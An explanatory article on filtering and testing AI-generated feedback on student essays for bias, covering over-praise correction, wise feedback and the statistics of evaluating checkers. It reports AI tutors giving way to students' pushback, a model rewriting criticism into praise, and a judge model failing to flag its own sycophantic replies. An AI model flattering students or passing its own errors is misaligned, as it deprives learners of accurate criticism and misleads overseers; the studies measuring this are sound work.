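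The kinder version contains no assumption about Lucía's English, so a bias checker would pass it. But "even more convincing" suggests that the paragraph is already convincing, and the only definite instruction left concerns the smallest of the three faults. Running the checker again can't reveal this loss, because it checks for offending words, not missing criticism. GPT-3.5 failed in a similar way in the peer-review rewriting test, where it turned a criticism of a paper's novelty into a compliment.

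A developer can automate much of the comparison between the original comment and its rewrite. Before the rewrite, a model lists the faults and next steps that the comment identifies, with a quotation for each. Afterward, ordinary software can compare the two versions word by word and reject any change outside the phrase that the bias checker quoted. If the repair needs a larger change, a second model or a person marks each listed item as kept, weakened or lost, and looks for praise that the original didn't contain. A comment with a lost item goes to a teacher or back for another attempt. The final wording still has to pass the bias checker.

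The list also shows when rewriting is the wrong response. "Only someone who can't be bothered would hand this in" describes no fault in the essay and gives no next step, so there is nothing to preserve, and the system should have the generator start again from the essay. The same goes for "Don't worry about evidence. Just filling a page is a real achievement for you!" Deleting the second sentence would leave Lucía with the advice not to worry about evidence, which is the worst part of the comment for her essay.

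The teachers' rewrites in *Mistakes Help Us Grow* (2023) could help a developer who wants examples. Researchers took 100 unsupportive remarks from transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, and teachers trained in growth mindset, the idea that ability develops with practice, wrote a more supportive version of each. The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to do the same. Spoken remarks in a mathematics lesson are quite different from written comments on an essay. The rewrites were also meant to be supportive, so anyone who uses the pairs to test a rewriter would have to check separately whether the criticism remains.

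### AutoFeedback: a second model that removes unearned praise

The most detailed measurement of one model correcting another's feedback concerns praise rather than bias. *Using Generative AI and Multi-Agents to Provide Automatic Feedback* (Guo, Latif and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoFeedback, a system built from two copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. One copy wrote the feedback. The other checked it for over-praise and *over-inference* (a conclusion about the student that the answer doesn't support) and revised the feedback if it found either.

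Over-inference, which means claiming more about a student than the work supports, is related to biased wording. "You understand how particles move" and "English is not your first language" can both be unsupported guesses, but only the second assigns the student to a group.

The middle school students watched a video of red-coated chocolate candies in cool, room-temperature and hot water, and had to explain what happened to the particles. Guo and colleagues chose 240 answers, half of which human markers had scored as "Beginning" and half as "Proficient". Researchers in science education then judged the feedback produced with and without the second model.

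| Fault | First model alone | After the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Over-praise | 37 of 240 (15.4%) | 3 of 240 (1.3%) |
| Over-inference | 68 of 240 (28.3%) | 17 of 240 (7.1%) |
| Both | 23 of 240 (9.6%) | 2 of 240 (0.8%) |

(The paper prints the figure for 68 comments as 27.20%, but 68 ÷ 240 is 28.3%.)

These are large reductions, but the researchers did not count how many sound comments the second model made worse. Between 112 and 158 of the original comments had neither fault, depending on whether the first two rows include the comments with both. The second model examined all of these and could have removed deserved praise or useful advice from any of them. The drop in over-praise does not rule this out, because deleting every compliment would have cut over-praise to zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the second model sometimes judged feedback wrongly and revised it badly, and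 that it did not fully repair some of the faults it detected.

The judgements are also less certain than they look. Two researchers separately labelled 30% of the cases and reached full agreement after discussion. One of them labelled the rest. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before the discussion.

A revision can remove false praise and still leave poor feedback. In one published example, a student had typed only "erljhfgefb,jkh". The first model's feedback included "It's great that you attempted to respond!" and a comment that the student was on the right path. The second model correctly identified the answer as gibberish. Its revision replaced the praise with the remark that the student had been "present to complete the task, which is a necessary step". The feedback still has a heading for strengths, and the model listed something under it that isn't a strength. It would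 have been more direct to tell the student that the answer was unreadable and ask for a new one.

In another case, a student had written "this shows how it dissolves". The first model inferred that the student was beginning to think about different temperatures, which the answer doesn't mention. The revision dropped that claim, but it gave away the explanation the exercise was supposed to elicit by telling the student to explain that particles move faster in heated water and slower in cooled water. The paper omits parts of the first draft, so it is unclear whether the draft had given the answer away too. A developer who measured only over-inference would count this revision as a success.

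### Praise and agreement in later studies

AI feedback contains a lot of praise even when nobody asks for it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026), seven models from 2024 commented on 35 group projects by trainee teachers in Italy. The prompt asked for impartial assessment and constructive suggestions and didn't mention praise, but all seven models praised every project.

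Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of comments criticised the project's overall approach. Criticism of the content varied more, from 14% of comments for one model to 86% for three others, and at most 14% of any model's comments corrected specific errors. GPT-4o did the counting, including for its own feedback, so small differences between the models mean little. The study didn't assess whether the praise was deserved, but if every project receives a compliment, students can't use it to judge whether their work is good.

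Some developers ask for this tone. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines a German platform where GPT-4 commented on a mock statistics exam, with standing instructions to "consistently use positive, motivating language". Before a school adds a second model to remove over-praise, it should check whether the first model's instructions call for it, because changing an instruction costs less than running another model on every comment.

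A related problem is *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a person at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested two AI tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both have newer successors. In each short conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back by using advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson, citing an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or appealing to the tutor's sympathy ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). The researchers then checked whether the tutor's second reply still corrected the misconception.

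Both tutors gave way about 14% of the time overall. GPT-5.2 did so more often than Claude when the student appealed to sympathy (18.1% versus 8.9%), but less often when the student used jargon (7.7% versus 17.9%). The rates were close when the student cited an authority, at 16.8% for GPT-5.2 and 15.3% for Claude.

The same two models also served as judges, and the results suggest caution about using an LLM judge to approve rewrites. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, although 322 counted as sycophantic after people settled the disputed cases. It flagged only 120 of Claude's replies, compared with a final count of about 317. Claude's totals as a judge were close to the final counts for both tutors. GPT-5.2 seems to have accepted warm, hedged language that people regarded as giving in, whichever model wrote it.

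Replies that both judges passed could still be sycophantic. The researchers checked 98 of them and found 10 that were. If that rate held for all the replies both judges passed, the tutors would have given way about 23% of the time instead of 14%, though 98 replies are too few for a firm estimate.

Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the objection that a softer answer may be sensible because blunt correction can make some learners give up. They accept that a tutor may be warm, tactful and cautious, but think it fails when it endorses or blurs a misconception it should correct. They describe the goal as "kind-but-correct". The same standard suits a rewritten comment. If a judge only has to decide whether the rewrite is supportive, it may approve the version that praises Lucía for considering parents. Requiring the judge to find "never answers the parents" in the new text gives it a definite item to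 look for.

A flag may also make a model back down, much as the student's plea did. A rewriter that receives the message "This comment is demeaning" may weaken a correct criticism. Neither of these studies tested for this, but a developer could attach false flags to a few dozen fair comments and count how many rewrites leave out a fault the original mentioned.

### Discouraging criticism and empty praise

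Some evidence supports gentler feedback. In *What Students Want to Hear After Failure*, Ramirez (2026) asked college students and instructors to rate short replies to a student with a disappointing exam grade. Students rated personal affirmation as the most effective, acknowledgement of their feelings as moderately helpful, and advice on solving the problem as the least effective, although they thought instructors gave advice most often. Instructors also rated affirmation and acknowledgement above advice, but most gave advice when they wrote their own replies.

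The study measured students' preferences, not their learning. A rewriter trained on such preferences could replace advice with affirmation and still receive excellent ratings. Graders of Zhang and Luo's system also gave it the highest marks for empathy and tone and the lowest for specific suggestions. Ramirez's findings are a good reason to add a sentence of support after a bad result, but they don't justify removing the advice on what to do next.

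Criticism can also fail, even when it isn't harsh, because the student doesn't trust the person who gives it. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013) argues that a Black student with a White teacher may be unable to tell whether a critical comment reflects the essay or a prejudice about Black students. If she suspects prejudice, it is reasonable for her to ignore the comment.

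The opposite worry is that praise can insult or mislead. Yeager and colleagues argue that if a student takes praise for mediocre work as a sign of low expectations, she may conclude that the teacher is stereotyping her. They cite experiments in which positive feedback from White evaluators lowered minority students' self-esteem under certain conditions.

Like praise, help and comfort may unintentionally signal to a pupil that the teacher expects little. Pedro (2026), in *Low expectations don’t always sound like low expectations*, reports this idea from a paper by the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues on how inequality between richer and poorer families can affect children at school. The paper is a narrative review that develops a theory from earlier research and doesn't test the idea itself.

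Other evidence is suggestive but weaker. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which children who felt over-praised did worse at school and had more depression than those who considered the praise accurate. This is only an association, and it may arise because adults praise struggling children more. In Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish*, a researcher who collected comments and edits from 139 teachers argues for feedback that gives students, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, more agency in their own work. Withholding criticism from some groups, a pattern Tan and colleagues found in AI feedback, would deprive those students of the information they need to exercise that agency.

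A student may give up after criticism she distrusts, but she may also learn nothing from unearned praise. The important question for a filter is whether criticism can be made easier to accept without removing any of it.

### Wise feedback

*Wise feedback* combines criticism with two messages, that the teacher has high standards and that the student can meet them. *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999) tested this approach with Black and White undergraduates, who received detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer on an essay. Some received only the criticism, some also received general praise, and some received the criticism with both wise-feedback messages.

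According to Yeager and colleagues' summary of the results, wise feedback made Black students less likely to suspect the reviewer of bias and raised their reported motivation. General praise did not improve their response compared with criticism alone, and White students responded much the same in every condition. In further experiments that separated the two messages, neither stating high standards nor assuring minority students that they could "do better" raised their motivation on its own. The experiments took place in a laboratory and relied on students' self-reports.

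Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in a school. In their first experiment, 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, commented as they normally would, with suggestions, encouragement and an average of eight corrections of spelling, punctuation or grammar per essay. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting to each essay, without the teacher knowing which student got which. Both notes began "I'm giving you these comments". The wise note added the reason "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them", and the neutral note added "so that you'll have feedback on your paper".

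| Students who revised their essay | Neutral note | Wise note |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 27% (3 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |
| White students | 64% (7 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |

After adjusting for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft, the researchers estimated the figures for Black students at 17% and 71%. That gap is striking, but the raw difference is four students. The wise note significantly increased revisions across the whole group. Its effect was significant among Black students but not among White students. However, the difference between those two effects was far from significant, so this experiment can't show that the note works better for Black students.

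Yeager and colleagues also divided the students by how much they trusted their school. They estimate that among Black students with low trust, none would revise after the neutral note and 82% would after the wise one. Among those with high trust, the estimate was 33% with either note. They call these results preliminary because the sample was small. In a second experiment, wise feedback improved the quality of the final drafts. In a third, students at a low-income high school were taught to interpret criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them, which raised Black students' grades.

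Later evidence is mixed. The UT Austin College of Liberal Arts reports that discipline incidents fell the year after the intervention and college enrolment rose more than five years later. Effects that large and lasting from such a small intervention need confirmation in a bigger sample. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) reports a test with 94 undergraduates that did not reproduce the original benefit. Those students already trusted their university and instructors, and they continued to do so whichever message they received. The result is consistent with the theory that the note helps only where trust is low, but also with the note having no effect.

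The school experiment is useful for a filter even if the size of the effect is uncertain. Students with either note received the same kind of criticism, with no difference in the number of corrections, but those with the wise note revised more. Encouragement didn't conflict with honest criticism there, but it does when a system makes a comment kinder by deleting the criticism, as the second rewrite of Lucía's feedback did. Yeager and colleagues also count substantive feedback as a necessary part of the method, because a student can't reach a high standard without knowing what to change.

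Adding the wise note to every AI comment would go well beyond this evidence. The students believed the note came from a teacher who knew them, and "I know that you can reach them" is much less credible from software that has seen one essay. The first two school experiments also included only students with average grades of B or C, because the researchers feared that students with D or F grades would find the note insincere. Yet those students probably receive the most criticism.

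### When teachers try to express high expectations

A fixed sentence also differs from an instruction to write in a certain spirit. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) reports an experiment by Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian in which 963 American teachers commented on the same mathematics work. The researchers varied the photograph of the student beside it. In half of the conditions, they asked teachers for specific feedback, as in normal practice. In the other half, teachers also had to emphasise their high standards and make clear that the student had the potential to meet them.

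| Feedback that contained | Normal instruction | High-expectations instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both strengths and weaknesses | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Positive remarks about mathematical ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Negative remarks about mathematical ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Negative remarks about effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The instruction made the feedback more complete and roughly halved the share of comments that mentioned neither a strength nor a weakness. But teachers also wrote more about the student as a person, and some of those remarks were negative, even though the instruction called for confidence in the student.

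The changes also depended on the photograph. Negative remarks about ability increased for both White and Black girls, and negative remarks about effort increased significantly for every group except White boys. Evaristo (2026) describes these differences as small in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to…*, an article from the University of Southern California. The teachers became no better at analysing whether the mathematics was right, and their suggestions were no more tailored to the student. The study didn't measure how students would respond. The students were also fictitious, so the teachers had no relationship with them, which may have affected the feedback.

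Nobody in this experiment used AI, but the result is relevant to developers who read about wise feedback and might tell the generator or the rewriter to "communicate high expectations". If a model reacted to that instruction as the teachers did, it would write more complete comments but also more remarks about ability and effort, which are the remarks most likely to belittle a student. A paired test with and without the instruction would show whether this happens, and whether it happens more for some groups of students.

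Until such a test exists, it is safer to separate the two jobs. Lucía's teacher can write a sentence about her own standards and her confidence in the class, under her name and only if she means it. The generator's comment can cover the missing evidence, the unanswered parents and the 52-word sentence.

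## Testing a filter before and after release

Most accuracy figures for filters come from texts unlike student feedback, so a school or developer has to test its own filter on its own comments. Labelled comments show how often the filter classifies individual comments correctly. Paired tests show whether different groups of students get different feedback, and whether the filter reduces or increases that difference.

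### Building the test set

Testing should start with a random sample of comments that the generator has written on real essays. Two people label each comment by the school's rule, without seeing the filter's results. This sample resembles everyday use but contains few violations. If 1% of comments break the rule, each labeller has to read about 5,000 to find 50 violations. At half a minute per comment, that takes more than 40 hours.

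The developer therefore has to add violations, and the most realistic ones come from the generator itself. Tan and colleagues got GPT-4o to link capital letters with "self-respect" by adding one sentence to the prompt, "The student is Asian." Similar sentences should draw some biased comments out of a school's own generator, in the style the checker will have to deal with. People can also edit a real comment and keep both versions:

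> Because English is not your first language, your last sentence runs on for 52 words.

> Your last sentence runs on for 52 words.

If the checker flags both, it is reacting to something other than the assumption about Lucía's English. Testers should keep results for real and invented violations separate, because the detector for Italian job advertisements did far better on artificial examples than on real ones.

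The acceptable comments should be chosen as carefully as the violations, because testing mostly on pleasant ones will miss the most damaging false positives. A workable set of 500 might contain 50 violations and three groups of 150 acceptable comments: harsh but fair comments, comments on essays about prejudice or disability, and comments picked at random. The comments on prejudice and disability essays should include quoted insults and the names of social groups.

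Developers usually adjust a filter's prompt after reading its mistakes on a set of comments, so its score on that set rises partly because the prompt now fits those comments. They should keep a separate test set and open it only when the filter is ready. If they change the filter because of what they find in the test set, they need new comments for the next test.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a filter flags harmless text or misses harmful text. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models on seven collections of general safety texts, with about 200 texts from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini had similar accuracy, at 83% and 85%, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. If the same pattern held for feedback, a school that deletes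 flagged comments would lose far more fair criticism with Gemma.

### What the sample size allows

Here are invented results for the 500 comments. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated so that about 95 of 100 repeated samples would produce a range containing the true rate.

| Part of the test set | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 of 50 | 80% (recall) | 67% to 89% |
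| Harsh but fair comments | 18 of 150 | 12% (false positive rate) | 8% to 18% |
| Acceptable comments on prejudice or disability | 24 of 150 | 16% (false positive rate) | 11% to 23% |
| Acceptable comments picked at random | 0 of 150 | 0% (false positive rate) | Below about 2% |

These intervals, apart from the one for zero, use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. For an observed rate p in n comments, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

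(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a filter catches 40 of 50 violations, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. A supplier who advertises "80% recall" based on that test may therefore be selling a filter that misses one violation in three. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many violations, so catching 160 of 200 would narrow it to 74% to 85%.

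The checker may still produce false positives despite the zero in the bottom row. If its true false positive rate were 2%, the chance of seeing none in 150 comments would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore makes rates above 2% implausible, but it is compatible with a rate of 1%, which would still mean 100 mistaken flags in 10,000 acceptable comments. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n comments supports the claim that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n.

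Pooling the three acceptable groups gives a false positive rate of 42 ÷ 450, or 9%, which doesn't match the rate for any of them. It also overstates the rate in everyday use, because the developer deliberately collected difficult comments. Suppose that 20% of the school's acceptable comments are harsh, 5% are on essays about prejudice or disability, and 75% are neither, and that the random sample represents that 75%. The expected rate is then 0.20 × 12% + 0.05 × 16% + 0.75 × 0%, or about 3%.

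Splitting the results by student group leaves little data for each group. If the 50 violations are divided equally among five groups, each group has 10, and catching 8 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94% for the detection rate. The developer can report these counts but can't claim that the checker catches violations equally well for every group. False positive rates are easier to compare because acceptable comments are plentiful.

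### Setting the threshold

Many checkers return a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system flags a comment. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, C_FP the harm from a false positive and C_FN the harm from a false negative, with correct verdicts causing no harm.

If the system flags the comment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it passes the comment, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

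(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version of this rule. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, not their units.

Suppose a school decides that a demeaning comment reaching a student is 20 times as bad as losing half a minute of a teacher's time. If a teacher reviews every flag and can release the comment unchanged, C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 20, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If software deletes flagged comments instead, a student loses a piece of advice with each false positive. The school might then set C_FP at 10, which raises the threshold to 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. A comment with a 15% chance of being a violation should therefore be flagged if a teacher will review it, but not if software will delete it.

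Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so it should not count a refusal as lost profit if the applicant would have repaid and as zero otherwise. Similarly, a teacher spends half a minute reviewing a flag whether or not it is correct. C_FN should therefore be the extra harm of passing a violation compared with flagging it, which is 19 instead of 20. Here that changes the threshold only from 4.8% to 5%, but the correction would matter if review took much longer.

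### Whether the score is a probability

The rule works only if, for example, about 30% of the comments that score 0.30 are violations. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A simple correction is to divide each score's log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a constant fitted on labelled texts. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

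The correction doesn't change any verdicts at a threshold of 50%, but it can at other thresholds. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.33, which just reaches the threshold for the system that deletes comments. A developer should correct the scores before applying the cost rule.

Scores from a test set with many violations need a further adjustment. Elkan proves a formula for moving a probability from one base rate to another, and it is easiest to use with odds:

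new odds = old odds × (odds of a violation in real use ÷ odds of a violation in the test set)

Violations make up 10% of the set of 500, so the odds are 1 to 9. If they make up 1% of real comments, the odds are 1 to 99. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 4 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9) = 0.36 for real comments, or a probability of 27%. The teacher should see a comment with this score, but software shouldn't delete it. The formula assumes that violations look the same in the set as in real feedback, and that acceptable comments do too. A set with extra harsh comments breaks that assumption, so it is better to fit the scores on comments drawn at random from each class and keep the difficult ones for measuring errors.

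Some models don't give usable scores. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Ferrer et al. (2026) asked models that graded students' answers how confident they were. One model's answers clustered between 0.7 and 0.9, with fewer than 1% below 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would have separated almost nothing. Models that reason at length can be worse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safety model for images and text that gave scores of practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When the researchers capped its false positive rate at 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

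If the checker gives only a yes-or-no answer, the developer can run it five times on each comment and use the share of runs that flag the comment as a score. This allows only six possible scores, and the repeat runs add nothing if the checker always gives the same answer for a given comment. The developer can instead test several versions of the prompt on labelled comments, weight each version's errors by how serious they are, and choose the version with the lowest total at the expected base rate of biased comments.

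### Running a paired test

None of these measurements can detect bias across comments. To test for it, the developer generates feedback on several hundred essays, at least three times each. Two runs use the ordinary prompt, and one includes a description of the student or a different name. The two ordinary runs show how much the feedback varies by chance. Du and colleagues included repeat runs and left the models at their default settings because teachers use them that way. A school's test should use the same settings, prompt and model version as the live system.

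The developer should change one thing at a time, so that the cause of any difference is clear. When the tool uses school records, the test should cover every field that reaches the generator, including earlier marks and support needs.

People then count the criticisms in each comment and note whether it deals with evidence or only with spelling. These raters shouldn't know which prompt produced which comment. This method measures feedback withholding most directly, but it is slow, so a word comparison helps find patterns across the whole collection.

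### Comparing the words

Suppose the feedback for each of two groups contains 10,000 words. "Evidence" makes up 60 of them when the prompt describes the student as an English learner and 90 when it doesn't. The odds of the word are 60 to 9,940 in one collection and 90 to 9,910 in the other. The difference between their logarithms is

ln(60 ÷ 9,940) − ln(90 ÷ 9,910) = −0.41

A negative number means that English learners see the word less often. e^−0.41 is 0.66, so their odds of seeing it are about a third lower.

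The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is roughly √(1/60 + 1/90) = 0.167. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z = −0.409 ÷ 0.167, or about −2.5. For a single word chosen in advance, a z beyond ±1.96 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, explain why z is better for ranking words than simpler measures. They compared Republican and Democratic speeches on abortion in the US Senate. Subtracting one party's percentages from the other's put common words such as "the" and "to" at the top of the lists. Ratios favoured rare words instead. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times those of Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants. Dividing by the standard error reduces this problem because rare words have large standard errors.

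A word that one group never receives is still a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Monroe and colleagues solve this by adding imaginary text to each collection, with words in their usual proportions. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 imaginary words to each side, using the proportions in the two collections combined. A word that occurs 0 times in one collection and 4 times in the other gets an extra 0.2 occurrences on each side. Its log-odds difference changes from infinite to about −3.0, but z is only −1.3, so it doesn't count as a finding. "Evidence" gets an extra 7.5 occurrences on each side, and its z moves only from −2.5 to −2.3.

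Monroe and colleagues also advise against deleting all common function words before the comparison. In the speeches they studied, "her" carried political meaning. In feedback, "we" and "our" can show that a model is addressing a student as a member of a group.

### Allowing for many words

If the developer tests 1,000 words and none of them differs, about 50 will pass the ±1.96 cut-off by chance. Tan and colleagues used that cut-off, required at least 30 uses of a word and kept only words that were significant for more than one model. The last condition removes many false positives, but they don't report a formal correction for the number of words tested.

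The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 words, z has to exceed about 4.1, and the result for "evidence" falls short. If the developer had named three words beforehand, such as "evidence", "claim" and "reasoning", the cut-off would be about 2.4, and the result for "evidence" would narrowly pass without the imaginary text. A sensible procedure is to search one set of essays for suspicious words and test only those words on a fresh set.

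A shuffling test also deals with another weakness of z, which is calculated as if every word were an independent draw, even though a single comment may use "evidence" four times. In each round, the computer goes through the essays and gives each one a 50% chance of having the labels on its two comments swapped. It then recalculates z for every word and records the largest value, ignoring the sign. After 5,000 rounds, the developer accepts a word only if its original z, also ignoring the sign, is larger than 95% of the recorded values.

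Du and colleagues also ran 5,000 shuffles, but they measured the distance between the two comments in a pair. Swapping the pair's labels doesn't change that distance, so they had to shuffle the comments across essays instead.

### Comparing feedback before and after the filter

The developer should keep every draft from the paired test, run the drafts through the complete filter, and repeat the comparison on the filtered feedback that students would have read. Suppose "evidence" falls from 60 to 45 occurrences per 10,000 words in feedback to English learners, and from 90 to 85 in feedback to the other students. The log-odds difference grows from −0.41 to −0.64. In that case, the filter has removed more of this vocabulary from the English learners' feedback and has probably added bias, although each rewritten comment may look fine.

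A filter could easily widen the gap in feedback between groups of students. Feedback to students described as low-achieving contains more words like "unclear" and "error", so a filter that reacts to negative wording would flag and soften more of it. A filter could also narrow a gap, for instance by removing put-downs that only one group receives. Somebody has to read the changed comments to find out which happened, because the numbers alone don't show it.

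Counting flags gives an earlier warning. Suppose that in 600 pairs the filter flags only the English learner's comment 40 times and only the other comment 20 times. If both comments were equally likely to be flagged, the split should be close to even. The difference gives z = (40 − 20) ÷ √(40 + 20), or about 2.6, which is hard to explain by chance. The extra flags may still be correct, which reviewers can check by reading those 60 pairs. If most are mistakes, the filter is treating the groups differently.

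### Monitoring after release

Once the filter is in use, teachers' decisions provide a steady supply of labels. The system should record whether the teacher released a flagged comment unchanged, edited it or deleted it, along with the original text, the final text and the versions of both models. Those records show the filter's precision and how it changes over time, but they don't measure missed violations, because teachers may never examine the comments the filter passed.

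To estimate recall, people have to read a random sample of unflagged comments. Suppose that in one term the filter passes 19,000 comments and correctly flags 40 violations. Reviewers read 300 of the passed comments and find no violations. That result is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1% among passed comments, so the filter could have missed 190 violations, and recall could be as low as 40 ÷ 230, or 17%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would mean reading 3,000 comments, which would take about 25 hours. A school can use its time better by reading more comments with scores just below the threshold, as long as it also keeps a random sample and analyses the two separately.

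Peter Gault, founder of the writing platform Quill.org, reports in *For Fair Writing Feedback, AI Needs a Teacher's Touch* (2025) that ten former teachers on Quill's staff check more than 100,000 student responses a year. He recommends comparing the AI with teacher-graded responses before each release, looking for patterns such as harsher treatment of multilingual writers, and continuing these checks after launch. This is the founder's own account and gives no error rates, so it shows that sustained review is possible but not how much bias it catches.

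The flag rate is tempting to use as a cheap substitute for review. In principle, a developer who knows the checker's recall and false positive rate can work backwards to the base rate:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the earlier example of 575 flags in 10,000 comments, this gives (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. If the true false positive rate were 5.5%, the answer would be 0.3%, and at 4.5% it would be 1.7%. When violations are rare, a small error in the false positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the new texts.

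Those error rates may also stop applying when the generator changes, even if the checker stays the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges decide whether two models' answers to exam questions were correct. Fiedler scored each judge by the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could reverse which model seemed better.

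Feedback on essays is a different task, but the same thing could happen when a supplier replaces a generator that writes openly biased comments with one whose bias is subtler. The checker would flag fewer comments because it missed more of the bias, and the school might wrongly conclude that the new generator is safer. A change to either model should therefore trigger a new test, with fresh comments from the current generator and another paired test. The old test set is still useful for comparing a new checker with the previous one.

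### What buyers are told to ask for

In England, the Department for Education publishes *Generative AI* product safety standards for suppliers and schools. The standards, updated in January 2026, call for testing with a "diverse and realistic range of potential users" and for testing new versions or models before release. Suppliers should also support their claims with transparent evidence, keep logs of prompts and responses, and have a formal complaints procedure. The standards rule out flattery, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", so feedback that over-praises students may fail to meet the standards as well as harm the students.

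These expectations do not certify a product, and the sections on filtering and testing set no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. A supplier could meet the wording with a filter that catches obscenities but misses every stereotype. For legal force, the department points to the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination, and to the duty of schools and colleges to consider equality when they make decisions.

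Knox (2026) reports in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* that only a few US states have laws directing schools to manage AI tools. According to Knox, Oklahoma requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom and bars AI from being the primary basis for a grade. She proposes that districts refuse to buy any tool that fails a bias test, in which an evaluator submits nearly identical work with different names and different signs of background and speech.

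This paired test belongs in the purchasing process, but the district has to decide beforehand how many essays to use and how large a gap it will accept before a filter fails. With enough essays, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, while a test with ten essays will miss a large one. Changes to speech patterns need separate treatment because they alter the writing itself and may justify different comments.

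In *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI*, Yu and Evans advise buyers to ask whether teachers can edit comments before students see them and whether the company has evidence for its claims. None of the ten criteria covers biased wording. In one criterion, they favour tools that let teachers enter a student's language, learning needs or cultural background. This kind of information changed the feedback a lot in paired tests, so a buyer who wants the feature should ask for paired-test results for each of those fields, with the filter on and off.

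The buyer should ask for the checker's test results as raw counts instead of percentages, including how many violations the supplier tested and how many harsh but fair comments the checker wrongly flagged. The contract can also require notice before either model changes, early enough for the school to rerun its own test set.
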